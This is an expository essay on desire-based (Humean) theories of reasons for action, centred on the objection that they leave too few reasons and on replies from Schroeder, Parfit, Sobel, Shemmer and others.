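# Desire-based theories of reasons and the objection that they leave too few reasons

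## What desire-based theories claim and why universal reasons trouble them

A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. The fact that it will rain is a reason to take an umbrella, and the fact that a joke will embarrass a guest is a reason not to tell it. According to desire-based theories, whenever a person has a reason to do something, that is partly because of something she wants. Philosophers also call these theories Humean, after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who described reason as the slave of the passions. The label is loose. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) suggest in *Practical Reason* that Hume may have been sceptical about all forms of practical reason, in which case he did not hold a desire-based theory.

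Desires vary from person to person, but some reasons, especially moral ones, seem to apply to everyone, including people who care nothing for morality. Many philosophers have therefore treated the Humean view mainly as something to refute. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Slaves of the Passions*, Mark Schroeder's book-length defence of the view, calls it the theory of practical reasons that people "love to hate". The dispute continues in Marko Jurjako's *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), which replies to four critics on questions including whether reasons depend on the desires people actually have or on improved versions of them.

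### Reasons, motives and desires

The word "reason" has two uses that are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates them with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason because it counts in favour of introducing the tax. If the Chancellor acts because of that fact, it is also her motivating reason, the consideration that moves her. A corrupt Chancellor might instead introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit is her motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce the tax.

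According to desire-based theories, people's normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of their acting, depend on what they want. This claim is controversial, unlike the claim that their motives depend on what they want.

A normative reason need not settle what someone ought to do. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and it remains a reason even if a guest's embarrassment outweighs it. A person can also have a reason without knowing about it. In *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder distinguishes an objective sense of "reason", which depends on the facts, from a subjective sense, which depends on what the agent believes. If there will be dancing at tonight's party, someone who loves dancing has an objective reason to go, even if they haven't heard about the dancing. The debate over desire-based theories concerns reasons in this objective sense.

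"Desire" is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Rival accounts tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, to where a person's attention goes, or to a kind of learning from reward. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, leaves the choice open and uses "desire" as a placeholder for whatever psychological state a given Humean theory needs. He requires only that the state be ultimately explainable in non-normative terms. Without that condition, the theory might be circular. If wanting a drink consisted in judging that one has reason to drink, a theorist could hardly explain the reason by appealing to the want.

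Some desires also depend on others. A person who wants a train ticket usually wants it only because she wants to get somewhere, so her desire for the ticket is instrumental. A final desire, which the encyclopedia calls "intrinsic", is a desire for something for its own sake. A desire can be both instrumental and final. For example, a father may want his daughter to do well for her sake and also because he would lose sleep if she did badly. The difference matters to a Humean because an instrumental desire has no purpose once the final desire behind it is gone. On a desire-based theory, the reasons someone has therefore depend ultimately on what she wants for its own sake.

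### Ronnie, Bradley and the Humean generalisation

Schroeder's central example is a party where there will be dancing. Everyone is invited, but Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley cannot stand it. The fact that there will be dancing is therefore a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. Since the two men differ only in what they like, it is natural to conclude that this difference in their psychologies explains the difference in their reasons.

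The same pattern appears wherever people pursue their own projects and tastes. In *You Only Get Out What You Put In* (2025), a defence of the desire-based view, Em wants hot coffee and so ought to warm the jug. Without that desire, nothing supports the "ought". The paper counts this as one of the view's main attractions, because the desire explains why the requirement binds Em in particular, with minimal metaphysical mystery.

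Humeans generalise from such cases to the thesis that for every reason any agent has, some desire of hers explains it, as Ronnie's desire to dance explains his. Schroeder distinguishes this thesis from a broader one on which other states, such as valuing, caring or taking pleasure, might explain reasons. "Explains" here means only that the desire is part of why the reason exists, so Ronnie does not have to think about his own desires when he decides to go. Schroeder (2010) later calls the Humean theory a parity thesis in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, because it puts all reasons on a par with Ronnie's while leaving open exactly how his psychology explains his.

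Critics point out that the single example of Ronnie and the party does not establish a thesis about all reasons. Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that psychology might sometimes bear on a person's reasons without always doing so, and they cite T. M. Scanlon's doubt that desires are the ultimate explanation even in the dancing case. This raises the question of why one should start from Ronnie rather than from an obvious moral reason, such as the reason to help somebody in need.

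Schroeder replies that reasons everyone has are poor cases for studying what makes something a reason for someone. To learn what makes a shape an ellipse, it helps to compare ellipses with egg-shapes and other ovals, since a feature they all share cannot be what distinguishes ellipses. The same is true of relations. Suppose that Eve were the ancestor of every human being. Her case would be nearly useless for learning what makes one person the ancestor of another, because every feature common to all humans would be a candidate. Japheth's case would be far more instructive, because he has many descendants and also many non-descendants. A reason that holds for everyone is like Eve's case, since there is no one without the reason to compare with those who have it, whereas Ronnie, who has a reason, can be compared with Bradley, who lacks it.

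Promises, as well as desires, can give some people reasons that others lack. Al has promised to meet Rose for lunch at the diner, and Andy has promised to visit his sick mother in hospital, so at noon they have reasons to go to different places. Schroeder replies that both men share a reason to keep their promises, which explains this difference. He thinks that plausibly no such shared reason explains the difference between Ronnie and Bradley, so he takes their case as the better guide to reasons in general. He presents the argument as defeasible, since it gives Humeans a motive for their generalisation but does not prove it.

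### The separate theory of motivation

The Humean theory of reasons is distinct from the Humean theory of motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), an entry on internal and external reasons, discusses both. The theory of motivation concerns how minds produce action, and holds that nobody acts without a desire and that beliefs alone are not enough to move anyone. The theory of reasons concerns what counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone acts. Someone could accept the theory of motivation and still hold that a callous person has a reason to help a stranger but lacks the desire she needs to act on it.

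A familiar argument, which many readers find in Bernard Williams's work on internal reasons, is meant to show that one theory follows from the other. If something is a reason for a person, it must be able to motivate her. If it can motivate her, she must have a suitable desire. So if she has a reason, she has a suitable desire.

The argument's difficulty is that "possible" can be read weakly or strongly. On the weak reading, it might mean only that the person would act on the reason if she were fully rational, or perhaps virtuous. The step from reasons to possible motivation is then plausible, but the step from possible motivation to an actual desire is not, since a person may fall short of rationality or virtue because she lacks certain desires. On the strong reading, "possible" means that her present psychology could produce the motivation. The step to desire then seems more plausible,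 but the argument assumes that reasons depend on her present psychology, which an opponent denies. Schroeder's argument from Ronnie and Bradley uses neither step, so the failure of this argument does not refute the Humean theory of reasons.

### The too-few-reasons objection

Suppose that Katie needs help. Her need seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, no matter what that person is like. Such reasons are universal, meaning that everyone has them regardless of what they want (Schroeder calls them "agent-neutral").

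A universal reason applies to everyone, without any condition on what they want. Humeans have difficulty with reasons of this kind, but not with general rules that include such a condition. The rule "Anyone who loves dancing has a reason to go where there is dancing" covers everybody, yet Bradley can accept it without having any reason to go to the party.

The hardest cases involve people who want none of the right things. Schroeder imagines Liz, who does not care about morality, about other people's pain or about anyone's approval. If torturing children is really wrong, it seems that Liz has a reason not to do it all the same. The too-few-reasons objection is that a desire-based theory cannot allow her this reason. It comes down to three claims:

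1. An agent has a reason to do something only if doing it promotes some desire of hers.
2. Some possible agent has no desire that refraining from torture promotes.
3. Every possible agent has a reason to refrain from torture.

Each claim is plausible alone, but the three cannot all be true. Suppose Liz is the agent described in claim 2. Claim 3 implies that she has a reason to refrain from torture. Claim 1 then implies that refraining promotes one of her desires, but according to claim 2 it promotes none.

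The Humean generalisation implies claim 1 about any particular act. An act "promotes" a desire, roughly, when it serves that desire, though theories differ over how much the act has to do to count. Claim 2 is supported by the fact that desires seem to be contingent. If one man can love dancing and another detest it, then presumably someone could lack every desire that decent behaviour serves. Such a person has to be stranger than an ordinary criminal. A torturer who fears prison has a desire that refraining promotes, so Liz must be indifferent to punishment and disgrace as well as to the child.

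Claim 3 rests on two ideas that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes. The first is that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever their desires. The entry's example is Hitler's ordering of genocide, which was presumably wrong even if it served some of his desires and frustrated none. The second is moral rationalism, the claim that a moral requirement always gives the agent a reason to comply. Together they imply that Hitler had a reason not to give the order. Claim 3 requires only that every agent have some reason to refrain from such acts, however weak.

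The objection has to cover possible agents as well as actual ones. Suppose everyone now alive had some desire that refraining from torture would help satisfy. A Humean could then grant each of them a reason to refrain. But on this view, anyone who lost the relevant desires would also lose the reason, and the objectors hold that nobody can escape a moral reason by ceasing to care.

The problem also extends to some reasons that not everyone has. Schroeder describes Larry, who walked out on his wife and infant daughter Anne two years ago and has not given them a thought since. Whatever Larry cares about, the fact that Anne is his daughter seems to be a reason for him to support her, though it is not a reason for a stranger to do so. Schroeder suggests that Larry's reason derives from a universal reason to see that the children one brings into the world have a good life. If so, an explanation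 of universal reasons would also explain Larry's reason.

### Which claim to give up

Objectivists such as Derek Parfit, Jonathan Dancy and Scanlon reject claim 1. On their view, as Wallace and Kiesewetter describe it, reasons are features of a person's situation that make an action worth choosing. Thinking about those features can motivate her even if the action serves nothing she previously wanted. So on this view, the child's pain is a reason for Liz whatever she desires.

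Schroeder keeps the link between reasons and desires and denies claim 2. He proposes that, for any agent, refraining from torture promotes something that agent wants, though what it promotes may differ between agents. Constitutivists, who derive reasons from what it is to be an agent, also deny that anyone like Liz is possible. David Velleman, for instance, has suggested that every possible agent shares certain aims. Christine Korsgaard appeals instead to principles that a person commits herself to by willing anything at all. Her view denies claim 2 only if such a commitment counts as a desire. Otherwise, she must reject claim 1.

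Michael Smith revises both claims by appealing to the desires people would have if they were fully informed and their desires didn't conflict. He expects that everyone would then come to want the same things, so even Liz's improved desires would count against torture.

One can also accept that Liz has no reason to refrain. Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist, holds that a person's reasons are whatever follows from her own values, which need not include morality. Early in her career, Philippa Foot held that moral requirements apply to everyone but give reasons only to people who care about morality; *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020) quotes her remark that there was "an element of deception in the official line about morality". J. L. Mackie and Gilbert Harman also rejected universal reasons. Mackie concluded that moral claims are false, and Harman that they bind only those who have implicitly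 entered into certain agreements.

Stephen Finlay questions what the claims mean. On his end-relational semantics, words such as "ought" and "reason" always describe a relation to some end, which speakers often leave unstated. "Liz has a reason not to torture" can then be true relative to the end of preventing suffering, even if none of Liz's desires gives her a reason to refrain. Claims 1 and 3 would conflict only if both were about the same end.

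Desire-based theories also face the opposite complaint, the too-many-reasons objection, that they grant people reasons they clearly lack. *You Only Get Out What You Put In* includes the example of Beadie, who wants to cause harm. On such a theory, it would seem that she ought to kick a puppy because of this desire.

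## The case for reasons that do not depend on desire

Objectivists such as Thomas Nagel, Parfit, Scanlon and Dancy hold that at least some reasons do not depend on what the agent wants. Subjectivists trace all of an agent's reasons to her own attitudes, and desire-based theories are the main form of subjectivism. Wallace and Kiesewetter class Parfit and Scanlon as realists about reasons, who hold that there are facts about what people have reason to do and that someone who deliberates is trying to discover them.

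### Value-based theories

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) contrasts desire-based theories with value-based theories, on which practical reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. Suppose a passer-by might save someone's life by calling an ambulance. On a desire-based theory, this fact gives him a reason to call only if calling would serve something he wants. On a value-based theory, the facts that make the life worth saving give him a reason to want the person to live and a reason to call. If he has that desire, it is a response to those facts and not part of his reason, which he would have even without the desire.

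Dancy takes a similar view of desires in general. He argues that when people want something, they are usually responding to what they see as a reason for wanting it, so any reason they have to act comes from whatever they are responding to. A Humean can reject this starting point, since people may want some things for no reason.

If value-based theories are right, many people have been badly mistaken, because desire-based theories were more widely accepted when Parfit wrote. He explains the mistake by pointing out that the two kinds of theory usually support the same actions. Most of what people want is worth having, so on either view they usually have some reason to pursue it. The theories differ more often about how strong a reason is. On most desire-based theories, its strength depends on the strength of the desire, while on value-based theories it depends on how good the result would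 be. When people prefer the less worthwhile of two things, as they often do, the theories may support different choices.

For Parfit, though, the deepest disagreement is about reasons for wanting things. If the passer-by doesn't care whether the injured person lives, a value-based theorist can say that he has a reason to care and is failing to respond to it. A desire-based theorist can say this only if caring would serve some other desire the passer-by has. That desire may serve another, but the chain has to end in something he wants without having any such reason to want it.

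### Whether Ronnie's reason comes from enjoyment

A value-based theorist still has to explain why the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go to the party and a reason for Bradley to stay away. Parfit and Scanlon argue that they have different reasons because Ronnie would enjoy the dancing and Bradley would not, not because they want different things. Parfit allows that a desire can matter indirectly. If Ronnie has been looking forward to the party all week, going may please him more, and missing it may distress or distract him. His reason is then the pleasure or the distress, which the desire only helps to cause.

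The two explanations have different implications when someone wants something he would not enjoy. Suppose Ronnie longs to dance tonight but, without noticing, has lost his taste for it and would be miserable. If his reason to go came from enjoyment, he no longer has it, however much he wants to go. This seems right, although a subjectivist who counts only well-informed desires could reach the same conclusion.

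In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, the subjectivist David Sobel (2011) argues that enjoyment helps objectivists less than it seems to. On Parfit's own account, a sensation is pleasant only because the person having it likes it, and nobody has any reason to like or dislike a sensation. So if two dancers have the same sensation and only one of them likes it, only that dancer has a reason to seek it out. That reason depends on a favourable attitude, and subjectivists have always said that reasons come from such attitudes.

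Parfit answers that likings are not desires, because a desire can concern the future and be fulfilled or unfulfilled, while a liking concerns only a sensation one is having now and cannot be fulfilled. But Parfit is comparing likings with one kind of desire, the desire to be in a state that one likes, and Sobel replies that a liking could still be a desire of another kind. Sobel also finds it hard to see how someone could like one sensation more than another without preferring it for how it feels. Roger Crisp offers a possible counterexample, a person who feels serious pain for the first time and briefly wants it for its novelty, without enjoying it. Sobel answers that this person wants the pain because it is new, not because of how it feels.

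Chris Heathwood accepts that pleasure involves desire but denies that this helps subjectivists. He thinks the reason comes from the whole state of having an experience while wanting it, not from the wanting alone. Sobel doubts that this is a real alternative to subjectivism, because Heathwood allows the experience to be of any kind as long as the person wants it. The experience then contributes to the reason only by being what the person wants.

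Even if likings are not desires, Ronnie's reason still depends on an attitude that he has no reason to have. A broad Humean theory, on which taking pleasure in something can serve the same role as desire, could accept Parfit's explanation of that reason. Parfit's account of pleasure also rests on likings that people have no reason to have, which weakens his complaint that subjective theories are "built on sand" because they rest on desires that people have no reason to have. To refute subjectivism in general, an objectivist therefore needs to identify a reason that depends on neither the agent's desires nor the agent's likes and dislikes.

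### The agony argument

Parfit's best-known argument concerns the time at which the agent has the relevant attitude. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines someone who knows that a future event will cause him a period of agony. This man has gone through ideal deliberation, which means that he knows the relevant facts and has reasoned without error. He still has no desire to avoid the agony, and avoiding it would not serve anything else he now wants. The argument runs as follows:

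1. Such a man is possible.
2. According to subjectivism, a person's reasons depend on his present desires, or on those he would have after ideal deliberation.
3. Subjectivism therefore implies that the man has no reason to avoid the agony.
4. But he does have a reason to avoid it.
5. So subjectivism is false.

Parfit claims only that the man might not care about the agony beforehand, and agrees that he will desperately want it to stop once it begins. The example is therefore consistent with the view that a state would hardly be agony if the person in it did not want it to stop. As Sobel remarks, people can believe that they will suffer in hell and remain unmoved. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described such pain as foreseen but not felt in advance. A vivid impression of the agony would probably change most people's minds, but Sidgwick thought that it would not change everyone's,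 and Sobel concedes this. One possible exception is enough for the argument, since subjectivism is a theory about every possible agent.

The argument extends the too-few-reasons objection beyond morality. In Liz's case, a subjectivist can follow Foot, Harman and Mackie and say that she has no reason to refrain from torture. It is much harder to say that a man has no reason to press a button now that would spare him a week of agony. His choice affects nobody else's interests, and there is no moral requirement for him to reject. A subjectivist also cannot reply that everyone has a reason to look after their own interests, because that is rational egoism, a different theory. Subjectivists allow that people may not care about their own interests.

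Nagel and others think that agony also gives reasons to people who will not feel it. Katz (2008), citing Nagel, observes that reasons to end suffering seem to apply to anyone able to end it, and doubts that we would discredit our sense that suffering is bad by tracing it to emotional reactions. But one could accept that the man has a reason to avoid his own agony and still deny that strangers have a reason to help him.

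### Whether future desires can supply present reasons

The man will strongly want the agony to stop once it begins, and a subjectivist might hope that this future desire gives him a reason now. Parfit replies that the subjectivists he has in mind count only present desires. Michael Smith tries to reach the same result through ideal deliberation. He argues that fully coherent desires would not contain arbitrary distinctions. A man who cares about present agony but not future agony draws such a distinction, as does the man in Parfit (1995) who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Parfit answers that a preference is arbitrary only when the facts about the options give no reason for it. On his view, calling the distinction arbitrary therefore assumes that some reasons come from the options rather than from desires.

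Under Sobel's Reasons Transfer Principle, someone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to make it easier to get. During the agony, the man's desire for it to stop will give him a reason to be free of it. By the principle, he therefore has a reason to press the button today, even though he doesn't now care about the future agony.

Sobel argues that subjectivists can accept the transfer principle, even though it applies to people whether or not they care about it, because they already accept another principle like this. They hold that people who have a reason to pursue an end have a reason to take the means to it, even if they dislike taking means. Neither principle requires anyone to want anything in particular. A principle that everyone has a reason to help people in distress would be different, because it could apply to someone like Liz even if it served none of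 her concerns. If philosophers still insist that the transfer principle is not subjectivist, Sobel is willing to give up the name. The theory would still trace every reason to something that a person happens to care about for no further reason.

Yonatan Shemmer, also a subjectivist, rejects the transfer principle. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) describes a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. He knows that a fall could leave him disabled and in pain, and he does not care. According to Sobel, following the principle would serve the mountaineer's concerns. Shemmer finds this circular, because the dispute is over whether concerns the mountaineer does not yet have should count now.

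Sobel's defence is that a person lasts through time, so the mountaineer's future concerns are as much his own as his present ones. He needs this point to answer Nagel, who suggested in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that any rationale for counting a person's future concerns might equally justify counting other people's. Sobel can reply that other people's concerns are not the agent's own. But Shemmer denies that a concern's belonging to someone determines when it matters. A person's birthday ten years from now is hers, but that gives her no reason to celebrate it today.

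If all of a person's concerns counted at all times, her past ones would count too. But a child's desire to drive a fire engine when he is fifty hardly gives him a reason to do so at fifty if he has lost interest by then. Sobel points out that his principle does not settle which desires create reasons in the first place. Perhaps only desires about the present can, in which case the child's desire never created a reason that could transfer. Shemmer considers this restriction ad hoc. It is also implausible, because most desires concern the future, such as a desire to dance tonight.

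A harder case is a scholar who knows that he will one day lose his intellectual interests and care only about money. He doesn't disapprove of that life, but he cannot see its appeal. The transfer principle implies that he already has a reason to help his future self get rich, which seems wrong to Shemmer. Sobel admits that he needs to say more about people whose present values oppose their future ones, but he notes that a narrower principle about avoiding agony would be enough to answer Parfit. That principle would avoid the scholar case, but its defenders would then need to explain why future agony counts when future greed does not. Parfit can explain this by saying that agony is worth avoiding, while greed may not be worth satisfying.

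Shemmer's own theory keeps the rule that only present desires are fundamental sources of reasons. He argues that people often misjudge what they care about. They can therefore have second-order reasons (reasons about how to treat their other reasons) to follow stable policies towards the future, which protect their decisions from concerns they only appear to have. The mountaineer may think he cares only about feeling free and still have a reason to follow a policy of giving weight to future pain. On this theory, future reasons sometimes count in the present, and how much they count varies from person to person.

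This works well for a mountaineer who is wrong about himself. Parfit's man, however, has no concern, even a hidden one, that avoiding agony would serve, so nothing seems to support a policy on his behalf. For this man, Shemmer has to reject step 4. Shemmer defends this by observing that people treat future considerations in many different ways, for example by smoking, driving fast or going without health insurance, and that we do not usually call them irrational for it. But someone who tolerates a friend's smoking may believe that the friend has a reason to stop and that other reasons outweigh it. Risking illness also differs from accepting certain agony when one could avoid it without giving anything up.

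The agony argument is therefore strongest against theories that count only present desires. Shemmer lists Williams, Schroeder and Street among the defenders of such theories. The argument is weaker against Sobel's theory, which implies that the man has a reason but relies on a principle that still needs justification.

### Larry and reasons that only some people have

Appealing to future desires does not help with the case of Larry, who walked out on his wife and infant daughter Anne. Parfit's man is bound to want his agony to stop, but Larry may never come to care about Anne, and then he will have no later desire from which a reason to support her could transfer.

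Schroeder derives Larry's reason from one that everyone shares. He suggests that this shared reason might be the fact that a person's children cannot provide for themselves and that she is responsible for their existence. Larry is responsible for his child's existence and the stranger is not, so the same reason requires different things of them. An objectivist can adopt this explanation as it stands, but a Humean must also find a desire that explains the shared reason, even in people like Larry.

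The case is awkward for value-based theories too. If reasons come from what is good, and it is equally good for Anne to be fed whoever feeds her, it is unclear why Larry should have a special reason to feed her. Schroeder (2010), in *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy*, argues that value-based theorists need agent-relative value to explain such obligations. Anne's being fed by her father could then be good relative to Larry without being good in the same way relative to a stranger. Schroeder does not believe that agent-relative value exists. The best sense he can make of it is that different people have reason to want different outcomes. But then reasons for action would depend on reasons for wanting, and the theory could not explain both kinds of reason in the same terms.

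An objectivist can avoid the problem by dropping the claim that goodness explains every reason. She can say that Anne's being Larry's daughter directly gives him reasons to care about her and to support her. This preserves the verdict about Larry, but the theory then accepts the special importance of parenthood without explaining it.

### Mixed views

On a mixed view, some reasons come from desires and others do not. Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he wants to dance, while Larry has a reason to support Anne regardless of what he wants. Parfit rejects this view because he thinks desires never provide reasons, but it is common among objectivists. In *What's Special about Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) reports Robert Nozick's observation that most opponents of the Humean theory accept Humean reasons and then add other sources of reasons or limits on the Humean ones. Ruth Chang, for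 example, has argued against Parfit and Scanlon that desires often provide reasons.

A mixed view is attractive because it fits most people's judgments about particular cases without redescribing any of them. The main complaint against it is that it is disunified. As Schroeder says, Ronnie's reason to go to the party and his reason not to murder both seem to be reasons in the same sense, so it is fair to ask what makes them both reasons. A defender can answer that both count in favour of doing something and that there is no more to say. Parfit holds that nobody can explain the concept of a reason in other terms, and Dancy doubts that anyone needs a general theory of where reasons come from.

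Two situations cannot differ in what people have reason to do unless they also differ in some non-normative way, for instance in what people want or what would hurt them. Schroeder thinks this pattern needs an explanation, and that a theory on which reasons consist in non-normative facts is well placed to provide one. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive, and does not expect it to persuade Dancy.

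A mixed theorist could unify her view by saying that everyone has a reason, independent of desire, to do what they want. Ronnie's reason would then be an instance of a universal one, as Larry's is. Schroeder asks what fact this universal reason could be. He imagines Brett, who wants to finish a doctorate in philosophy and also wants to become a rock star. Brett's reason to work on his dissertation is that it will help him finish the doctorate. His reason to record an album is that he needs one to get a record contract. Schroeder cannot find any single fact that counts in favour of both activities, let alone one that also counts in favour of Ronnie's going to the party. A mixed theorist can avoid this challenge by treating desires as a basic source of reasons, but she then has two basic sources with nothing to connect them.

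Sobel raises the same worry about matters of taste. He thinks that once objectivists admit that a preference for chocolate over vanilla gives someone a reason to choose chocolate, they will struggle to explain why other desires do not give reasons in the same way. Chang has made a preliminary case that an objectivist theory can coherently include such reasons, but Sobel remains sceptical. Even if he is right that many desires give reasons, it does not follow that nothing else does. To show that a second source is unnecessary, a Humean would have to explain both Larry's reason and the reason to help Katie by desires alone.

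## Hypotheticalism and how different desires could support one reason

In his own theory, hypotheticalism, Schroeder tries to explain all reasons, including these, by desires alone. He set it out in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), and in a later summary he describes the book's goal as a "possibility proof". Hypotheticalism is one version of the Humean theory, so if it can survive the standard objections, the Humean theory can too.

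Schroeder answers the too-few-reasons objection by saying that refraining from torture would promote something Liz wants, even if she shares no particular desire with everybody else. His answer requires that people with quite different desires can all have the same reason.

### The definition

On Schroeder's definition, a fact R is a reason for an agent X to do an act A when two conditions hold:

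1. X has a desire whose object is p, which means that X wants p to be the case.
2. The truth of R helps explain why X's doing A promotes p.

In Ronnie's case, R is the fact that there will be dancing at the party, A is going to the party, and p is that Ronnie dances. This fact helps explain why going would promote what Ronnie wants, so it is a reason for him to go. It does not help explain why going would promote anything Bradley wants, so it is not a reason for Bradley.

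As Bedke (2008) notes in *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, "explain" here concerns what is true because of what, whether or not anyone would find the explanation helpful or has thought of it. Schroeder also means the definition to say what having a reason consists in. Ronnie does not need a further reason to do what he wants, because having a reason to go just is having a desire that going would promote, where something explains why it would.

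### Desires as background conditions

Schroeder thinks that Ronnie's reason is simply that there will be dancing, and that his liking for dancing is a background condition, which has to hold for the dancing to be a reason for him. Many philosophers, Humean or not, would say that Ronnie's full reason is that there will be dancing and that he likes to dance. They assume that whatever has to be true for a fact to be a reason must be part of the reason. Schroeder calls this the "no background conditions" view and points out that we do not think of other things in this way. Someone has to meet certain conditions to be president of the United States, but the conditions are not part of the president.

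Universal reasons depend on treating a person's desire as a background condition for her reason, not as part of it. If each person's desire were part of her reason, no two people could have the same reason. Everyone might still have some reason to help Katie, but no single fact would be everyone's reason. If desires are only background conditions, the fact that Katie needs help can be a reason for any number of people, even if a different desire makes it a reason for each of them.

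One person's reason can also rest on several desires. In Schroeder's example, Susan would like some coffee. One reason for her to visit the lounge is therefore the fact that coffee is available there. She also wants to talk shop about an idea she has had, and philosophers tend to gather and talk shop where there is coffee, so this desire makes the same fact a reason for her to go. If she lost either desire, she would still have the reason because of the other. She would lose the reason if she lost both desires and wanted nothing else that the lounge could provide.

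Schroeder has another argument for putting desires in the background. Someone who deliberates well thinks about her reasons. If her desires were part of her reasons, she would have to think about her desires to deliberate well, and this seems too self-absorbed.

Bedke objects that the definition leaves Ronnie without a sensible reason to dance once he is on the dance floor. When Ronnie put on his shoes, left the house and found a space, some fact explained why each step made his dancing more likely. Now the definition requires a fact that helps explain why his dancing promotes his dancing. That dancing makes it more likely that he dances only restates what needs explaining, just as saying that Joe is six feet tall doesn't explain why he is six feet tall. Perhaps the explanation is that by dancing he makes it the case that he dances, but nobody would recognise that as a reason to dance.

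Ronnie will usually have other desires that dancing promotes, such as a desire to enjoy himself, and the definition can then yield a better reason. But Bedke argues that the theory does not guarantee this. A traditional Humean could say that Ronnie's reason is that he wants to dance. Schroeder ordinarily cannot, because on his theory people with different desires can share a reason only if those desires are background conditions and not part of the reason itself. The objection suggests that the definition sometimes picks out the wrong fact as the reason, though it doesn't show that Ronnie has nothing to gain by dancing.

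### How little an act has to do to promote a desire

One fact can be a reason for people with different desires to do the same thing only if doing it promotes something each of them wants. Whether it does depends on how much an act must do to count as promoting a desire.

Some accounts set a strict condition on when a desire gives someone a reason to act. Christine Korsgaard describes Humeans as holding that only a desire to do an act can give someone a reason to do it. This cannot be right even for Ronnie, whose desire to dance gives him a reason to go to a party. A more common view is that an act promotes a desire only if the act is necessary to satisfy it. Schroeder traces this view to Kant's discussion of what people must do to achieve their ends, and he thinks it gives the wrong results about reasons.

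In his example, you are driving home from work, want to be there by six, and can take any of three routes. Timely will certainly get you home by six, but it goes through an ugly part of town. Compromise is prettier and gives you a fifty-fifty chance of being home by six. Scenic is exactly as pretty as Compromise, but it will certainly make you late.

Taking the route Timely is not necessary for getting home by six, because the route Compromise might also get you there by then. If promotion required necessity, you would have a reason to take one or the other but, oddly, no reason to take Timely and no reason to take Compromise. Schroeder thinks that you obviously have a reason to take Timely, just because you want to be home by six.

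He argues that you have a reason to take Compromise as well. If you care enough about the scenery, it may make sense to choose Compromise over Timely. But it would not make sense to choose Scenic over Compromise, because they are equally pretty and the chance of getting home by six counts in favour of Compromise. If that chance were only a third, a quarter or one per cent, you would have to care more about scenery to prefer Compromise to Timely, but Compromise would still be better than Scenic, by a smaller margin. So a desire gives you some reason to do something that has even a one per cent chance of satisfying it, but not something that has no chance.

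The argument has no moral premises, so Schroeder has grounds for weakening the requirements for promotion other than wanting to rescue moral reasons. He also denies that a reason's weight depends on how well the act promotes the desire, so a reason based on a one per cent chance need not be very weak.

### Reasons that almost any desire would support

Susan has two desires that support the same reason. Schroeder's overdetermination hypothesis is that some reasons have the support of every, or virtually every, possible desire. If the reason not to torture is like this, Liz has it because of the desires she has, whatever they are. She would also keep it if she lost any one of her desires, since the others would still support it.

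The second result matters to Schroeder. In *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, Evers (2009) separates two claims that Schroeder makes about moral reasons. The weaker claim is that everyone necessarily has them. A theory could secure this by finding one desire that every agent must have, as David Velleman tries to do. The stronger claim is that having a moral reason doesn't depend on having any particular desire, even a necessary one. Only something like overdetermination would secure that.

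Schroeder's most developed example concerns what to believe. Mary wants a new pair of shoes. If she is wrong about any proposition, however remote from shoes, that mistake may lead to others, until one of them makes the shoes harder to get. So her desire for shoes gives her a reason to believe that proposition only if it is true. Almost any other desire could support the same reason, since a similar chain of mistakes could frustrate it.

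Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about whether all reasons for belief come from people's goals. Thomas Kelly raised the too-few-reasons objection there in 2003. Willoughby, in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, discusses Charles Côté-Bouchard's example of Max, who missed the last episode of his favourite series and does not want to know how it ends before he watches the rerun. A reliable colleague blurts out that a character dies. Max seems to have a reason to believe the colleague, although doing so would serve none of his goals and would frustrate one.

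On Schroeder's approach, the information might still be useful to Max, who might need it to win a radio competition that afternoon or to talk to someone he has a crush on. Willoughby replies with a version of the case in which Max cares only about getting through the day and watching the show. An all-powerful god ensures that what Max believes about the ending will not affect either goal, so there is not even a small chance that believing the colleague will help. The case is far-fetched, but it is relevant because the claim at issue is about every possible agent.

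Other replies give up either the claim that any goal can support these reasons or the claim that the reasons are universal. Côté-Bouchard proposes that everyone has one relevant goal, to act on genuine reasons. In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) compares having well-supported beliefs to being healthy. Health helps with nearly everything, including careers, friendships and sport, so people speak as if everyone had a reason to be healthy, although someone in constant agony whose only goal is to end it might not. Good habits of belief are useful in a similarly broad way, which explains why reasons to follow the evidence are so common and stable without making them strictly universal.

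Mary's case is unusually favourable to Schroeder because people can use true beliefs to pursue whatever they want. If Mary were trying to avoid being given shoes, true beliefs would help her with that too. In most cases, it is hard to see how one act could serve people who want opposite things, because an act that makes an outcome more likely makes the opposite outcome less likely by the same amount.

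It is less obvious that helping Katie is useful for every purpose. Schroeder says only that it is "not incredibly implausible" that acting morally does as much for nearly any desire as Compromise does when the chance of arriving by six is minuscule. Katie might return the favour, for example, and a favour, like a true belief, is useful to people with many different aims. But someone whose only desire is that Katie get no help seems to be an exception, since helping her is certain to frustrate that desire. To maintain that everyone has the reason to help Katie, a Humean has to show that nobody could have that desire without also having another that helping her would promote.

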